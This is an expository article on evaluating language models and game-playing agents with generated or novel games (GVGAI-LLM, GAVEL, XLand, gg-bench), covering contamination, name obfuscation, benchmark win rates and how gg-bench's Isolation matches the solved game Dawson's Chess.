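TerminationSet
  SpriteCounter stype=door limit=0 win=True
  SpriteCounter stype=hero limit=0 win=False

wwwww
wHTDw
w...w
wwwww
```

The sprite set lists the objects and how they move. The level mapping assigns each object a letter, so a level can be drawn in text, here with dots for empty floor. Each line of the interaction set names two objects and what happens to the first when they touch. The termination set gives the conditions for winning and losing. In this game the hero removes the door by touching it and wins when no doors are left. The trap kills the hero, so the shortest solution is down, right, right, up.

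Swapping the two names in the last interaction gives `trap hero > killSprite`. The hero now destroys the trap by touching it, so the shortest solution becomes right, right. A player who had memorized the old route would still win, but more slowly. With the reverse edit, a player who had memorized "right, right" would walk into the trap and die. An evaluator who wants to detect recall should therefore choose edits that make the old solution fail.

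The same swap in the other two interactions has different effects. With `hero door > killSprite`, the door kills the hero and nothing removes the door, so the game can't be won. With `wall hero > stepBack`, the hero can walk through walls, but the shortest way around the trap still takes four moves. The three swaps produce one game with a new strategy, one broken game and one in which the new rule hardly matters. The text alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so a generator has to play or solve the games.

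### Language models on GVGAI games

*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adapts the GVGAI framework for language models. At each step the model receives the rules translated into English (for example, that when the player touches a key, the key disappears and the player now has it), the level as a grid of characters with a legend, the available actions and its own position. The model answers with one action. The standard prompt leaves out earlier states and moves, so a model can adapt to the written rules but can't learn from what happened earlier in the game. Each step takes roughly 5,000 tokens, or 8,000 for reasoning models.

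The benchmark measures win rate, reward, the share of steps that are meaningful, and how quickly a model wins. A step is meaningful if it changes the score or the visible state, unless it is part of a quick back-and-forth. An overall score averages the win rate, the reward, the share of meaningful steps and an inverted count of steps. Win rates are a safer guide than this average, which can mislead. GPT-4o-mini won 80% of its games of Butterflies and none of its games of Brainman, but its overall scores were close, at 0.512 and 0.450.

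GPT-4o-mini played all 118 games, with up to five levels each. It won 10.27% of the time and never won on 477 of the 540 levels. A revised version of the study compares nine models on six games, with five attempts at each of five levels. The table gives win rates in percent for five of the models and for olets, a search program that once won the GVGAI competition.

| Player | Aliens | Boulderdash | Escape | RealSokoban | Sokoban | Zelda | Average |
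|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 0 | 36 | 4 | 28 | 8 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-r3.2 | 28 | 0 | 60 | 24 | 56 | 64 | 39 |
| o3-mini | 80 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 52 | 72 | 41 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 68 | 76 | 54 |
| olets | 100 | 56 | 68 | 0 | 24 | 76 | 54 |

Li, Lin and colleagues conclude that the search programs did best overall, but Gemini 3 Flash has the same average as the strongest of them. It has a large lead in Escape and Sokoban but no wins in Boulderdash. All nine models are older than the Gemini 4 models that lead Game Arena, so the zeros for Boulderdash are a poor guide to what a current model could do.

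Many failures had little to do with the novelty of the rules. Models confused rows with columns, or kept walking into a wall between them and a key. Losing games contained an average of 137 consecutive steps of this kind, compared with 14 in winning games. Some models lost track of the player. The player's symbol changes from `nokey` to `withkey` when it picks up a key, and Gemini Pro sometimes responded as if the player had vanished. Adding a history of up to 20,000 tokens gave mixed results. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 16% to 64% in Aliens, while o3-mini fell from 52% to 16% in Sokoban, and none of the differences remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

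*Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents* (Jiwatode, Fuchs and colleagues, July 2026), a follow-up, tests navigation alone with three VGDL games written for the purpose: a maze, a maze with a key, and a maze with two coloured keys and doors. Small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, won about 33%, 24% and 17% of the time, respectively. Win rates also fell from about 40% on the easiest levels to 12% on the hardest. The layouts were new, but finding a key to open a door is among the oldest ideas in video games, so this is a test of position novelty. The results also show how much the ability to read a grid limits scores, even when the rules are familiar.

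### How new the games are

*GVGAI-LLM* has "infinite games" in its subtitle, but its scores come from 118 published ones. Anyone can download their VGDL files, and Li, Lin and colleagues note that many imitate existing arcade or independent games. Some of the levels are old too, such as those in RealSokoban, which come from XSokoban, a public collection by human designers. Although these levels are well known, only DeepSeek-r3.2 won more than 4% of its attempts at them. As with Connect Four, a low score doesn't show that the material was new to the models.

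Jiwatode, Dockhorn and Rosenhahn (2026), in *From Gameplay Traces to Game Mechanics*, tested models' knowledge of nine of these games. They gave a model ten frames of play and asked it to choose the game from a list of descriptions. With descriptions by human experts, Qwen3-8B was right about 80% of the time. When it wrote the descriptions itself from only the games' names, its accuracy fell to about 45%. The researchers conclude that its knowledge of the rules is limited. But random guessing among nine games would be right only 11% of the time, so the names clearly gave the model useful information. It may have partly remembered the games and partly inferred their rules from suggestive names. A larger model may have learned more about them.

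Recombination makes new rules easily, but the best way to play may stay close to that of a parent game. The descendant of Yavalath has new rules, yet most of its tactics come from Yavalath or Go, so a model that knows both has an advantage. Sometimes the new rules don't affect play at all. Todd and colleagues report that GAVEL often adds equipment that the game never uses, such as dice. Ludii can't report which rules took effect during play, so a program can't easily filter out these additions.

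The direct comparison between generated and known games goes back to Vonderlind's 2024 thesis, *Automatically testing the out-of-distribution reasoning capabilities of LLMs/AGI systems*. Vonderlind designed a small rule language called Grid-Games, generated games from it, and tested three prominent models on them and on tic-tac-toe. The models did much worse on the generated games. This was an early sign that success at a famous game need not carry over to new ones, but tic-tac-toe is a poor baseline because it is among the simplest games as well as the best known. The gap therefore reflects both the models' inability to rely on memory and the added difficulty of the generated games. The thesis includes a measure of complexity for the generated games, but using it as a control would require known games of matching complexity and a reference player on both sets.

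### Withheld seeds, neutral names and measured distance

Evaluators can generate unpublished games with GAVEL, whose code and trained model are public. A run takes about 48 hours on a single graphics card. Keeping the random seed secret would keep the output private. To show afterwards that they didn't pick a seed to suit one model, the evaluators could publish a cryptographic hash of the seed before the test and the seed itself later. They would also have to keep the games offline. Todd and colleagues put three of their GAVEL games on the Ludii website, where web crawlers can find them.

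Keeping the seed secret hides the particular games in a test, but doesn't stop them from resembling other games made by the same generator. A developer can run that generator with other seeds and train a model on thousands of its games. If the training games and the private games descend from the same few parent games, as GAVEL's do from 14, the model will have trained on close relatives of the private games. Varying the parent games helps, as does changing the generator between tests.

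Neutral names remove hints that an object's name gives away. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, tested their effect on 35 public games in the Stanford language. Models had to work out the exact state of a game after five given moves. The researchers left the rules alone and replaced the names with numbered placeholders, unrelated dictionary words or random strings. These are the shares of exactly correct answers, in percent:

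| Names | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.4 | 59.1 | 38.9 | 13.3 |
| Placeholders | 58.3 | 42.7 | 8.3 | 1.0 |
| Dictionary words | 52.3 | 31.3 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Random strings | 64.3 | 41.1 | 7.9 | 5.9 |

Świechowski and colleagues call the overall decline mild and infer that the stronger models did not depend on having seen the games. That is reasonable for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-OSS lost at least three quarters of its correct answers. The decline reflects more than memory, because meaningful names also make it easier to keep track of a state. Dictionary words hurt all four models the most, probably because a piece called "chair" or "forest" brings its own associations. Random strings are better than invented-sounding themes for removing hints while adding little confusion.

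Names can also lead a model to follow rules that aren't there. The public description of `farmers`, a trading game, lacks two rules that common sense would suggest. Under these rules, a player who buys or grows one commodity would lose what they held of another. The Gemini models applied the missing rules anyway. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the description contained mistakes, it pointed out the omissions, so it could tell that the written rules differed from the ones it was using. An evaluator can check for this error in generated games by recording which unwritten rule would explain each wrong answer.

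The last remedy is to measure how far a new game lies from the old ones and keep only the distant ones. GAVEL's grid does this crudely. Its two numbers capture only about 28% of the variation in Ludii's 510 properties, so very different games can land in the same cell. Jiwatode, Dockhorn and Rosenhahn instead had a model summarize 80 GVGAI games in English, converted the summaries into vectors, and sorted them into nine clusters. This method works for choosing a varied set of games, but because it compares descriptions, it would probably place the race to 15 far from tic-tac-toe, even though they are the same game.

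A better measure of novelty would compare how the games play. An evaluator could take a program that is strong at the parent game, update only its list of legal moves, and compare its play in the new game with that of a program trained on the new game from scratch. If the old program does nearly as well, the strategy is not very new, even if the rules look unusual. In the maze above, the old route still wins after the trap becomes harmless, so the evaluator would have to count moves to see that it is no longer the best route. The method requires a training run per game, which is practical for small games but would take a lot of compute for hundreds of larger ones.

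Researchers working on search programs have also become concerned about familiar games. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.5 Flash to write and improve game-playing algorithms. It developed them on 50 games from OpenSpiel, a public library that includes chess, Hex and several kinds of poker. It then tested them on 19 other OpenSpiel games, including Amazons, Hanabi and Twixt, and on 360 games that a program had converted from rules in ordinary language into C++ code. A further test used neural networks trained on 17 games.

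The evolved algorithms ranked above PUCT, the standard search method behind AlphaZero, in 65% of the development games, 62% of the held-out games and 70% of the 360 converted games, so their advantage did not shrink outside the development set. With the neural networks, the figure was 53%, indistinguishable from a tie. These results measure search algorithms that look ahead with a working copy of the game, not a language model playing unaided. The 19 held-out games were new to the evolutionary process but not to Gemini, which wrote their evaluation rules and may well have been trained on text about Amazons. However, every algorithm in the comparison used the same evaluation rules, so any such prior knowledge would have helped them all.

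## XLand, where the training games are known

XLand is a 3D virtual playground in which Google DeepMind trained agents in 2021 and again in 2023. The agents had read nothing about games, and all their experience came from tasks that DeepMind's own generator produced. The researchers could therefore establish exactly which games an agent had played and check whether any resembled a test game. GAVEL can produce a game that nobody has seen, but its makers can't search a language model's training text for similar games.

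The project began as an attempt to overcome the limits of AlphaZero. AlphaZero had beaten the champion programs at chess, shogi and Go, but DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) points out that the program had to train separately on each game.

### Worlds, goals and other players

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) builds each task from a world, a goal for every player, and the programs that control the other players. The world is a landscape of tiles and ramps, with objects in three colours and four shapes. A goal joins simple conditions, such as being near, seeing or holding something, with "and", "or" and "not". Hide and seek needs only one condition per player. The seeker must see the hider, and the hider must stay out of the seeker's sight. The agent receives its own goal and a first-person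 view. Each task lasts 900 time steps, and the agent earns a point for every step in which its goal holds.

A 9×9 grid allows more than $10^{16}$ landscapes, and the goals allow more than $10^{37}$ two-player games. Since a huge space can still be full of near-copies, Stooke and colleagues also defined a distance between two goals:

$$d(g, g') = \frac{\text{situations in which only one of the goals pays}}{\text{all possible situations}}$$

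Suppose the goal is to be near a purple sphere. If the player must also be near a yellow sphere, the payoff changes in one of the four possible situations (near purple but not near yellow), so the distance is 1/4. If yellow replaces purple, the payoff changes in two of the four, so the distance is 1/2. By this measure, changing a colour is a bigger step than adding a condition, although colour has almost no effect on how to play. The distance therefore detects some near-copies but would miss a disguised one, such as the race to 15.

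The test set had 1,678 pairs of worlds and games, each with seven different co-players, for 11,746 tasks. Stooke and colleagues generated these tasks first and kept them out of training. They used a separate validation set to steer the training, after removing from it every game and world within a certain distance of one in the test set.

### First attempts in 2021

The final agent had trained on about 700,000 games. It earned some reward in 95% of the test tasks, including every task that a person could have solved. This is an easy standard to meet, because one rewarded time step out of 900 is enough. Its median score was 112% when measured against the best mixture of agents from earlier training, so the score is relative, like an Elo rating.

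The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, and knowing the training games helped explain the agent's results on them. The agent played hide and seek well, though the game had never come up in training. But it had played games in which it had to see another player who was pursuing some other goal, so half of hide and seek was familiar. In another task, the agent had to build a ramp to reach an object across a chasm, but it fell in and stayed there. It probably made this mistake because no training world had contained a place that a player couldn't escape. When a language model fails at a new game, nobody can trace the failure to its training in this way.

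On a selection of the handmade tasks, another 30 minutes of training raised the agent's score from 39% to 77% of the theoretical maximum. But training changes the network's weights, so this gain doesn't show that the agent could adapt while playing.

### A task with a hidden rule

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) introduced the second version of XLand, designed to test adaptation during play. It added production rules, each with a condition and a list of new objects. When the condition is met, the new objects replace the ones named in the condition. A task can hide a whole rule from the player, or only an object or a relation in it.

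Here is a small invented task, modelled on one of theirs called Wrong Pair Disappears:

```
goal:     hold(player, black cube)
objects:  yellow sphere, purple pyramid, black pyramid
rule 1:   near(yellow sphere, purple pyramid) -> black cube
rule 2:   near(yellow sphere, black pyramid)  -> nothing
```

There is no black cube at the start, so the player has to make one. Suppose the task hides the two pyramids in the rules. The agent then sees this:

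```
rule 1:   near(yellow sphere, hidden object 1) -> black cube
rule 2:   near(yellow sphere, hidden object 2) -> nothing
```

The agent can tell that it should bring the sphere to one pyramid and not the other, but it can't tell which. If it carries the sphere to the black pyramid, both objects vanish. It can't make the cube without the sphere, so it earns nothing in this trial.

The world then resets, but the agent keeps its memory. In the second trial it has learned the rule, so it takes the sphere to the purple pyramid, the cube appears, and its score rises. If a trial lasts 20 seconds and the agent picks up the cube after 12, it earns reward for the remaining 8. In the third trial it has also learned the route, so it can go straight to the right place, pick up the cube after perhaps 7 seconds and earn reward for 13.

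DeepMind's generator makes longer versions of this puzzle. It picks a goal, adds a chain of one to four rules that leads to the goal, scatters up to ten irrelevant objects, and adds dead-end rules that use up something the player needs. With these rules, XLand has at least $10^{40}$ possible tasks. The main single-player agent trained on a pool of 25 billion of them.

### Scores by number of trials

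Bauer and colleagues trained the agent, AdA, by meta-reinforcement learning. It played a very large number of tasks, each one to six times in a row, so that it learned to use early trials to do better in later ones. They then tested it on 1,000 tasks from the same generator, using new worlds and excluding any task whose goal and rules together matched those of a training game.

The network's weights stayed fixed during the test. The researchers gave AdA 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 13 trials at a task and recorded its reward in the last one. To put easy and hard tasks on the same scale, they divided that reward by the best result of a copy that had trained further on the test tasks. With more trials, AdA improved on over 80% of the tasks. The gain from one trial to two was especially large, and scores kept rising up to 13 trials, more than twice the most it had in training, then levelled off. An agent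 that trained with up to 24 trials per task kept improving for much longer, so training limited the ability to adapt.

The comparison with people used 30 handmade tasks and 100 players, who first practised on 23 other tasks. People remember tasks they have attempted, so each player attempted each task only once, with a fixed number of trials between one and eight. Each combination of task and number of trials had about 19 results. Both AdA and the people improved with more trials, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as theirs.

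The comparison is better evidence of how quickly each group improves than of its overall skill. The human players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores, so Bauer and colleagues also plotted each group's results relative to its own best. "Human timescale" refers only to the test itself, before which AdA had trained for 100 billion steps, more than a century of play at the game's normal speed.

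### Why one score is not enough

In the task with the two pyramids, three players who can all handle the controls would have these chances of making the cube, if the right pyramid is chosen at random for each new version of the task:

| Player | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses afresh each time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Remembers what happened | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Already knows the answer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

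The second trial is needed to distinguish a player who adapts from one who guesses. The world and the weights are the same in both trials, so any improvement must come from what the player remembers of the first. If a player wins the first trial far more than half the time over many versions, it must have had information that the task was supposed to hide. An evaluator could use this to check for contamination.

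The random choice matters because a habit learned in training can look like skill on a single task. Two of the handmade tasks share a layout, with a yellow cube on the right and a black cube on the left, but differ in which cube is the goal. With few trials, AdA did worse when the goal was the yellow cube. Bauer and colleagues suspect that it had learned in training to prefer black cubes or going left, which would have helped it on the black-cube task.

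A first attempt may also include some adaptation that doesn't show up in the score. In one run from 2021, the agent had to put a purple cube near both a black cube and a yellow cube while keeping those two apart. It pushed the cubes around for about 50 seconds until the arrangement was right, then stopped. Stooke and colleagues interpret this as experimentation, but also write that the agent stumbled on the solution. A second trial would have helped to distinguish experimentation from luck, since an agent that had learned from the first trial should have finished faster.

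Rising scores show that an agent has adapted, but they don't identify what it has learned. Some of the 30 handmade tasks have no production rules and only require finding an object in a large world, so any improvement comes from learning the map. To isolate the rules, Bauer and colleagues made four tasks that share a layout and a goal, each with three fully hidden rules. One requires bringing together two objects of the same colour, while another requires triggering all three rules. The four tasks look identical at the start, so the player can only tell them apart by trying things.

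A language model may recognise the game after a few rounds and begin to recall advice about it, which would also raise its score. In XLand, researchers can check for this by searching the training games. To rule it out for a language model, they would need games whose hidden rules were chosen at random after training.

### Grid worlds and language models

*XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) is an open-source version of XLand on a flat grid, with millions of ready-made tasks. It runs at millions of steps per second, so researchers without DeepMind's resources can train an agent and keep a full record of what it has played. The agent gets even less information than AdA did. According to *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it sees only a small area in front of it, isn't told the goal or the rules, and receives a single reward at the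 end if it has met the goal. The simulator stores the rules, so a program can compute the steps that solve each task. *XLand-100B* (2024) collects training records from nearly 30,000 of these tasks and reports that common methods of learning from such records struggle on new tasks.

Language models are sometimes used in these worlds to help train other agents. In *ARM-FM* (2025), which includes tests on 1,000 XLand-MiniGrid tasks, a language model writes a small program that rewards progress towards the goal, and a separate agent learns to play.

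*EvoBelief* (2026) uses the language model Haiku 4.5 to play in MiniGrid, the older grid world on which XLand-MiniGrid is based. The model did well where the world mostly worked as it expected, but failed almost completely where one hidden rule contradicted its expectations. The EvoBelief harness runs experiments, writes down the rules they support and plans with them. In the two settings with such a hidden rule, the full system averaged 79% on the development levels. Without the experiments it averaged 0.4%, and a planner without the learned rules did no better. This is good evidence of adaptation, though much of it happens in the harness. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a related weakness in a grid with undisclosed rules, where some agents committed too early to their first guess about the rules.

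*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) applies a training method like AdA's to a language model. The model trains by playing several rounds in a row of games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack, and is then tested on different games, including Mastermind and mazes. The test games differ from the training games far more than XLand tasks differ from one another, but the model had probably read about Mastermind before this stage of training. The same uncertainty applies to SIMA 2, a later DeepMind agent that acts in several 3D virtual worlds, according to NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*.

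### New tasks from the same generator

AdA's 1,000 test tasks were new, but they came from the same distribution as its training tasks, because the generator picked both by the same procedure and with the same probabilities. All $10^{40}$ tasks use four shapes, three colours and four relations (touching, near, holding and seeing), with or without a "not". After billions of such tasks, an agent may have learned that a missing object usually comes from bringing two others together and that some combinations are traps. On a new task, it would then only have to find out which combinations make the object and which are traps. This is real adaptation, but within a family of games that the agent knows very well, so the results don't show how it would do in another kind of game.

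Even within the family, the number of training tasks matters. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks scored higher on the test than agents of the same size trained on a pool of 200 million, and the gap was larger for the larger network. Bauer and colleagues think large networks are especially prone to overfitting the smaller pool, meaning they learn its particular tasks too closely.

The handmade tasks are somewhat further from the training distribution. In one called Spacer Tool, two objects must come together, but both disappear if the player lifts or touches them, so the player has to push them with a third object. People could solve this task, but AdA couldn't. Situations that call for a tool are extremely rare in XLand's training tasks. AdA still failed when Bauer and colleagues let it watch an expert human solve the task in the first trial, although this had helped it with some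 other tasks. Even Spacer Tool has the same controls, physics and objects as the training games, so it is only moderately far from them.

A stricter test would leave a mechanism out of training. For example, researchers could train an agent without any rules that destroy objects, then test it only on games that have such rules. XLand-MiniGrid makes this practical, and researchers could confirm from the training record that the agent had never encountered the mechanism. Evaluators can't remove anything from a language model's training data, but they can choose private games that differ from the public ones, as the designers of ARC-AGI-3 did.

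## gg-bench, where a language model writes the games

XLand's generator can only combine the parts that its designers gave it, but a language model could in principle write a game with any mechanic that fits in a rulebook. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's reasoning model o1 to build gg-bench, a set of 126 two-player games. The worry is that o1 learned about games from much the same internet data as the models being tested, so its games may not be new to them. One of the games, Isolation, is a problem that mathematicians solved in 1956.

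### From 1,000 rulebooks to 126 games

Verma and colleagues asked o1 for a new game rulebook 1,000 times. The prompt specified a two-player game that runs in a text console, is easy to code, ends quickly, has no draws and lets a skilled player consistently beat an unskilled one. It also ruled out anything similar to Go, chess, tic-tac-toe or Nim, in which players take counters from piles and whoever takes the last one wins. o1 then wrote a Python program for each rulebook. In one of the games, Clash of Powers, each player holds the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and plays one per round. The higher number wins the round unless it is exactly double the other, in which case the lower one wins. The first to win three rounds wins the game. Generating all the games cost $1,162.

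The first filters removed games that would not run properly. Verma and colleagues dropped programs with an exponentially large set of moves, which word games tend to have, and programs that crashed when players making random moves tried them. GPT-4o-mini then test-played the remaining games, and the researchers dropped any that took more than 100 moves or an hour and a half.

Verma and colleagues then trained a self-play agent for each game. Each agent trained for a million steps, first against random play and later against earlier copies of itself, and the researchers saved a copy every 250,000 steps. In a match, the agent simulated 100 continuations from the current position before each move. The four saved copies played one another, with six matches per pair. If no copy beat another more than 80% of the time, the researchers discarded the game. Otherwise, they took the pair with the most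 lopsided results and made the loser the opponent for the language models.

Using the weaker agent guarantees that the opponent is beatable. In many small games one side can force a win, so against a perfect agent on that side, every model would score zero regardless of skill. The chosen opponents lose to their stronger copies 91% of the time on average, so a high score is possible. However, a model's win rate depends on how weak its opponent is. It also measures the quality of each move less well than regret would, because a blunder doesn't lower the win rate if the opponent fails to exploit it.

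The 80% rule is less strict than it sounds. Over six matches it requires at least five wins, and two equally good players would produce a result that lopsided 14 times in 64. Four copies make six pairs, so if the pairs were independent, a game of pure luck would pass with a probability of

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{14}{64}\right)^6 \approx 0.77$$

One game that passed, Divide and Conquer, seems to involve no real decisions. Players take turns dividing a shared number by one of its prime factors, and whoever reaches 1 wins. In the game as Verma and colleagues describe it, the order of the divisions can't affect who wins. For example, 60 is 2 × 2 × 3 × 5, so reaching 1 always takes four divisions and the second player always wins.

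### Win rates in May 2025

Each model played 30 matches of each game. It received the rulebook, the current board and a list of legal moves, and had to try again if its answer was not on the list. These are the average win rates over the 126 games, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 7.4 ± 2.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 ± 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 8.9 ± 2.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.5 ± 3.1 |
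| o3-mini | 31.1 ± 5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.5 ± 5.1 |
| o1 | 36.3 ± 6.0 |

The last three are reasoning models, and Verma and colleagues see their lead as a sign that explicit reasoning is critical for these games. That is probably right, but the prompt widened the gap by requiring models to reply with only the number of their move. The reasoning models could still think before replying, while the other four had to choose without writing down any analysis.

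Most of GPT-4o's failures were losses rather than invalid moves. o1 lost one match of a game called Cross Over after trading pieces while its own side of the track was open. One of its pieces never left the starting square.

All seven models in the table predate May 2025, and there appear to be no published runs of gg-bench on newer ones. A full run is fairly expensive (o1's cost $2,547). Current models would very likely do better, so the figures are of historical interest only.

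### What the filters let through

The filters changed the mix of games a great deal. The last column of this table shows how many games of each kind survived, calculated from the shares before and after filtering.

| Kind of game | Share of the 1,000 (%) | Share of the 126 (%) | Survived (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 20.3 | 36.7 | 23 |
| Board | 33.2 | 27.6 | 10 |
| Combat | 31.1 | 9.4 | 4 |
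| Chance | 6.9 | 11.7 | 21 |

A number game was about six times as likely to survive as a combat game. Verma and colleagues suspect that number games are the easiest to program, while the conditions for winning a fight are hard to describe and code. Every stage of the pipeline favours simple rules, because o1 has to program the game without bugs, the trial run has to finish, and a small network has to get good at the game within a million steps. A strange game with many interacting rules can fail at any stage. In GAVEL too, the least familiar games were the most likely to be broken.

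When Verma and colleagues used an older model, GPT-4o, in the same pipeline to write 1,000 games, only 10 passed the filters. Eight of those were tic-tac-toe or close variants of it, with names like Quantum Duel and Cosmic Match, although the prompt had ruled out tic-tac-toe by name. The prompt for the programming step may have contributed, because it included a complete tic-tac-toe program as a formatting example. This left GPT-4o little code to write for a copy of tic-tac-toe, which would have helped the copy pass the filters.

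### Isolation is Dawson's Chess

Verma and colleagues measured the originality of o1's games with Dolos, a program that detects plagiarized code. They compared each game's code with that of the other 125 and recorded the highest similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median was 0.41, against 0.72 for the plagiarized examples on the Dolos website. This is decent evidence that the games differ from one another, but the comparison included no published games. Comparing code would also miss a disguised copy such as the race to 15.

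Isolation is the paper's example of a board game. Two players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13. Neither player may claim a square next to a claimed one, and a player wins by leaving the other without a move.

The first player can always win. With the squares numbered from 1 to 13, the first player takes 7, which also puts 6 and 8 out of play and leaves two separate rows of five. Then, whenever the second player takes a square $s$, the first player takes $14 - s$, the matching square in the other row. That square is always free, because the two rows matched before the second player moved and a claim in one row doesn't affect the other. For example, if the second player takes 3, the first player takes 11, and only 1, 5, 9 and 13 are left. The second player then takes 1, the first takes 13, the second takes 5, the first takes 9, and the second player has no move.

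Solipsys' *The Independence Game* (2017) describes the same game with dots in place of squares, gives this strategy for any odd number of dots, and notes that the game is equivalent to Dawson's Chess, which T. R. Dawson published in 1935. In Dawson's Chess, two rows of pawns face each other across one empty rank, and a player who can capture must do so. Advancing a pawn forces captures that take its file and the neighbouring files out of play, much as claiming a square in Isolation removes the adjacent squares.

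Ferguson's *A Note on Dawson's Chess* restates the rules in terms of piles of counters. A player may remove a pile of one counter, take two counters from any pile, or take three counters from any pile and, if they wish, split the rest into two piles. Isolation has the same moves if each run of free squares counts as a pile. Claiming a lone square uses up one square, claiming the end of a longer run uses up two, and claiming a square further in uses up three and may split the run.

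Mathematicians give games of this kind an octal code, whose digits show what a player may leave of a pile after removing one counter, two counters and so on. Each digit is the sum of 1 if the player may leave nothing, 2 if they may leave one pile and 4 if they may leave two. Isolation and Dawson's Chess both have the code .137. The 1 means that a player can remove a single counter only when it is the whole pile. The 3 is 1 + 2, so removing two counters may leave nothing or one pile. The 7 is 1 + 2 + 4, so removing three may leave nothing, one pile or two.

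Isolation, the game o1 wrote, differs from Dawson's 1935 problem only in its winning condition. Ferguson notes that the player who moves last loses in Dawson's problem, whereas in Isolation that player wins. Richard Guy and Cedric Smith solved this second version, called normal play, in 1956. An evaluator who reversed the winning condition to make Isolation new would therefore end up with Dawson's problem.

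The reversed game would still be a good test of habit. Taking the centre of 13 squares remains a winning first move, but a player who then mirrors to the end makes the last move and loses. If the first player takes 7 and the second takes 3, the first player should take 10 instead of the mirror move, 11. That leaves 1, 5 and the pair 12 and 13, which allow three more moves, so the second player has to make the last one.

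### Looking a game up

Evaluators could find matches like this one mechanically. In games where both players have the same moves and the last to move wins, every position has a value. The value is 0 if there are no moves left. Otherwise it is the smallest whole number that is not the value of any position one move away. The player to move can win exactly when the value is not 0.

In Isolation, a row of one or two squares has the value 1, because every move empties it. A row of three has the value 2, because a player can leave nothing (value 0) or one square (value 1). A row of four has the value 0, meaning that the player to move loses, because every move leaves a row of one or two squares, which has the value 1. When a move splits a row, the values of the two new rows combine by binary addition without carrying, so two equal rows give 0, which explains the mirroring strategy.

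For rows of 0 to 13 squares, the values are 0, 1, 1, 2, 0, 3, 1, 1, 0, 3, 3, 2, 2, 4. These numbers begin the entry *Sprague-Grundy values for Dawson's Chess (octal game .137)* in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a searchable public catalogue of such lists. The value for 13 squares is 4, which confirms that the first player can win.

Light Out Duel, like Isolation, is an old game that appears in gg-bench. Players switch off one light or two adjacent lights in a row of seven, and whoever switches off the last one wins. The English puzzle writer Henry Dudeney published the same game in 1908 as Kayles, with bowling pins instead of lights. OEIS's *Sprague-Grundy values for the game of Kayles (octal games .77 and .771)* lists a nonzero value, 2, for a row of seven, so the first player can also win this game, by switching off the middle light and then mirroring the opponent's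 moves.

In Reach 27, players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever hits 27 exactly wins. The first player can always win by adding 7, then bringing the total to 17 and then to 27. If players count down from 27 instead of up to it, the game becomes one of taking one to nine counters at a time from a pile. That is a simple relative of Nim, which the prompt had excluded.

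So at least three of the fifteen games in the paper's two lists of examples are old, though this is weak evidence of the share among all 126. On the scale of four novelty levels, these three are new only on the surface. A model that wins them may be recalling a solution, or it may be using transfer, since mirroring works in many symmetrical games and a player can try it without knowing the older games.

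### Can a model write a game it hasn't read?

o1 sometimes wrote a whole old game under a new name, and no step in the pipeline was designed to detect this. Critics can also object that a model only recombines what it has read, but copying a whole game is a worse problem. Recombination by itself is not serious, because it can produce new rules and new strategy, as it did when GAVEL added captures to Yavalath. Human designers also borrow mechanics all the time.

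Verma and colleagues defend the method on two grounds. The first is that anyone can rerun the pipeline to get new games. This is practical, since the whole batch cost $1,162, or about $9 per surviving game, not counting the training of the agents. A new batch solves the problem of later models training on the 126 published games, but the same game-writing model, with the same prompt and filters, will presumably keep rediscovering older games like Kayles. A stronger model may do this less often, and o1's games were certainly more varied than GPT-4o's, but a stronger model has also been trained on text about Kayles.

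Verma and colleagues also point out that models can write games that they cannot play well. o1 won only 36% of its matches at games it had written. This is less surprising than it sounds, since a person can write out the rules of chess correctly and lose every game. The result does show that o1 had no reliable winning strategy stored for most of these games, but that is weak evidence that the games were new, since models can also do badly at a famous game such as Connect Four. o1 could also have won easily at Isolation and lost at less familiar games, which the average would not show. Verma and colleagues suggest measuring how performance varies with novelty in future work. If models did better on old games than on new ones of equal difficulty, it would suggest that familiarity had raised their scores.

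Rerunning the pipeline may also become less effective as developers start to train on games of this kind. In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 design 80 games for training smaller models and kept 26. All of the games fit one of three templates: placing pieces on a grid, betting, or trading. Adding variants and three older games brought the training set to 336.

GameSmith also has stricter checks than gg-bench. A second model, Qwen3-32B, writes its own program from each game's specification, and the game passes only if both programs give the same results for the same moves. When Li, Zhang and colleagues deliberately reversed the rule for who wins, this was the only check that caught the error. An error of this kind would penalize a model for following the rulebook. Verma and colleagues checked ten gg-bench games by hand and found all ten correct, but that is still compatible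 with an error rate of up to about 26% across the set.

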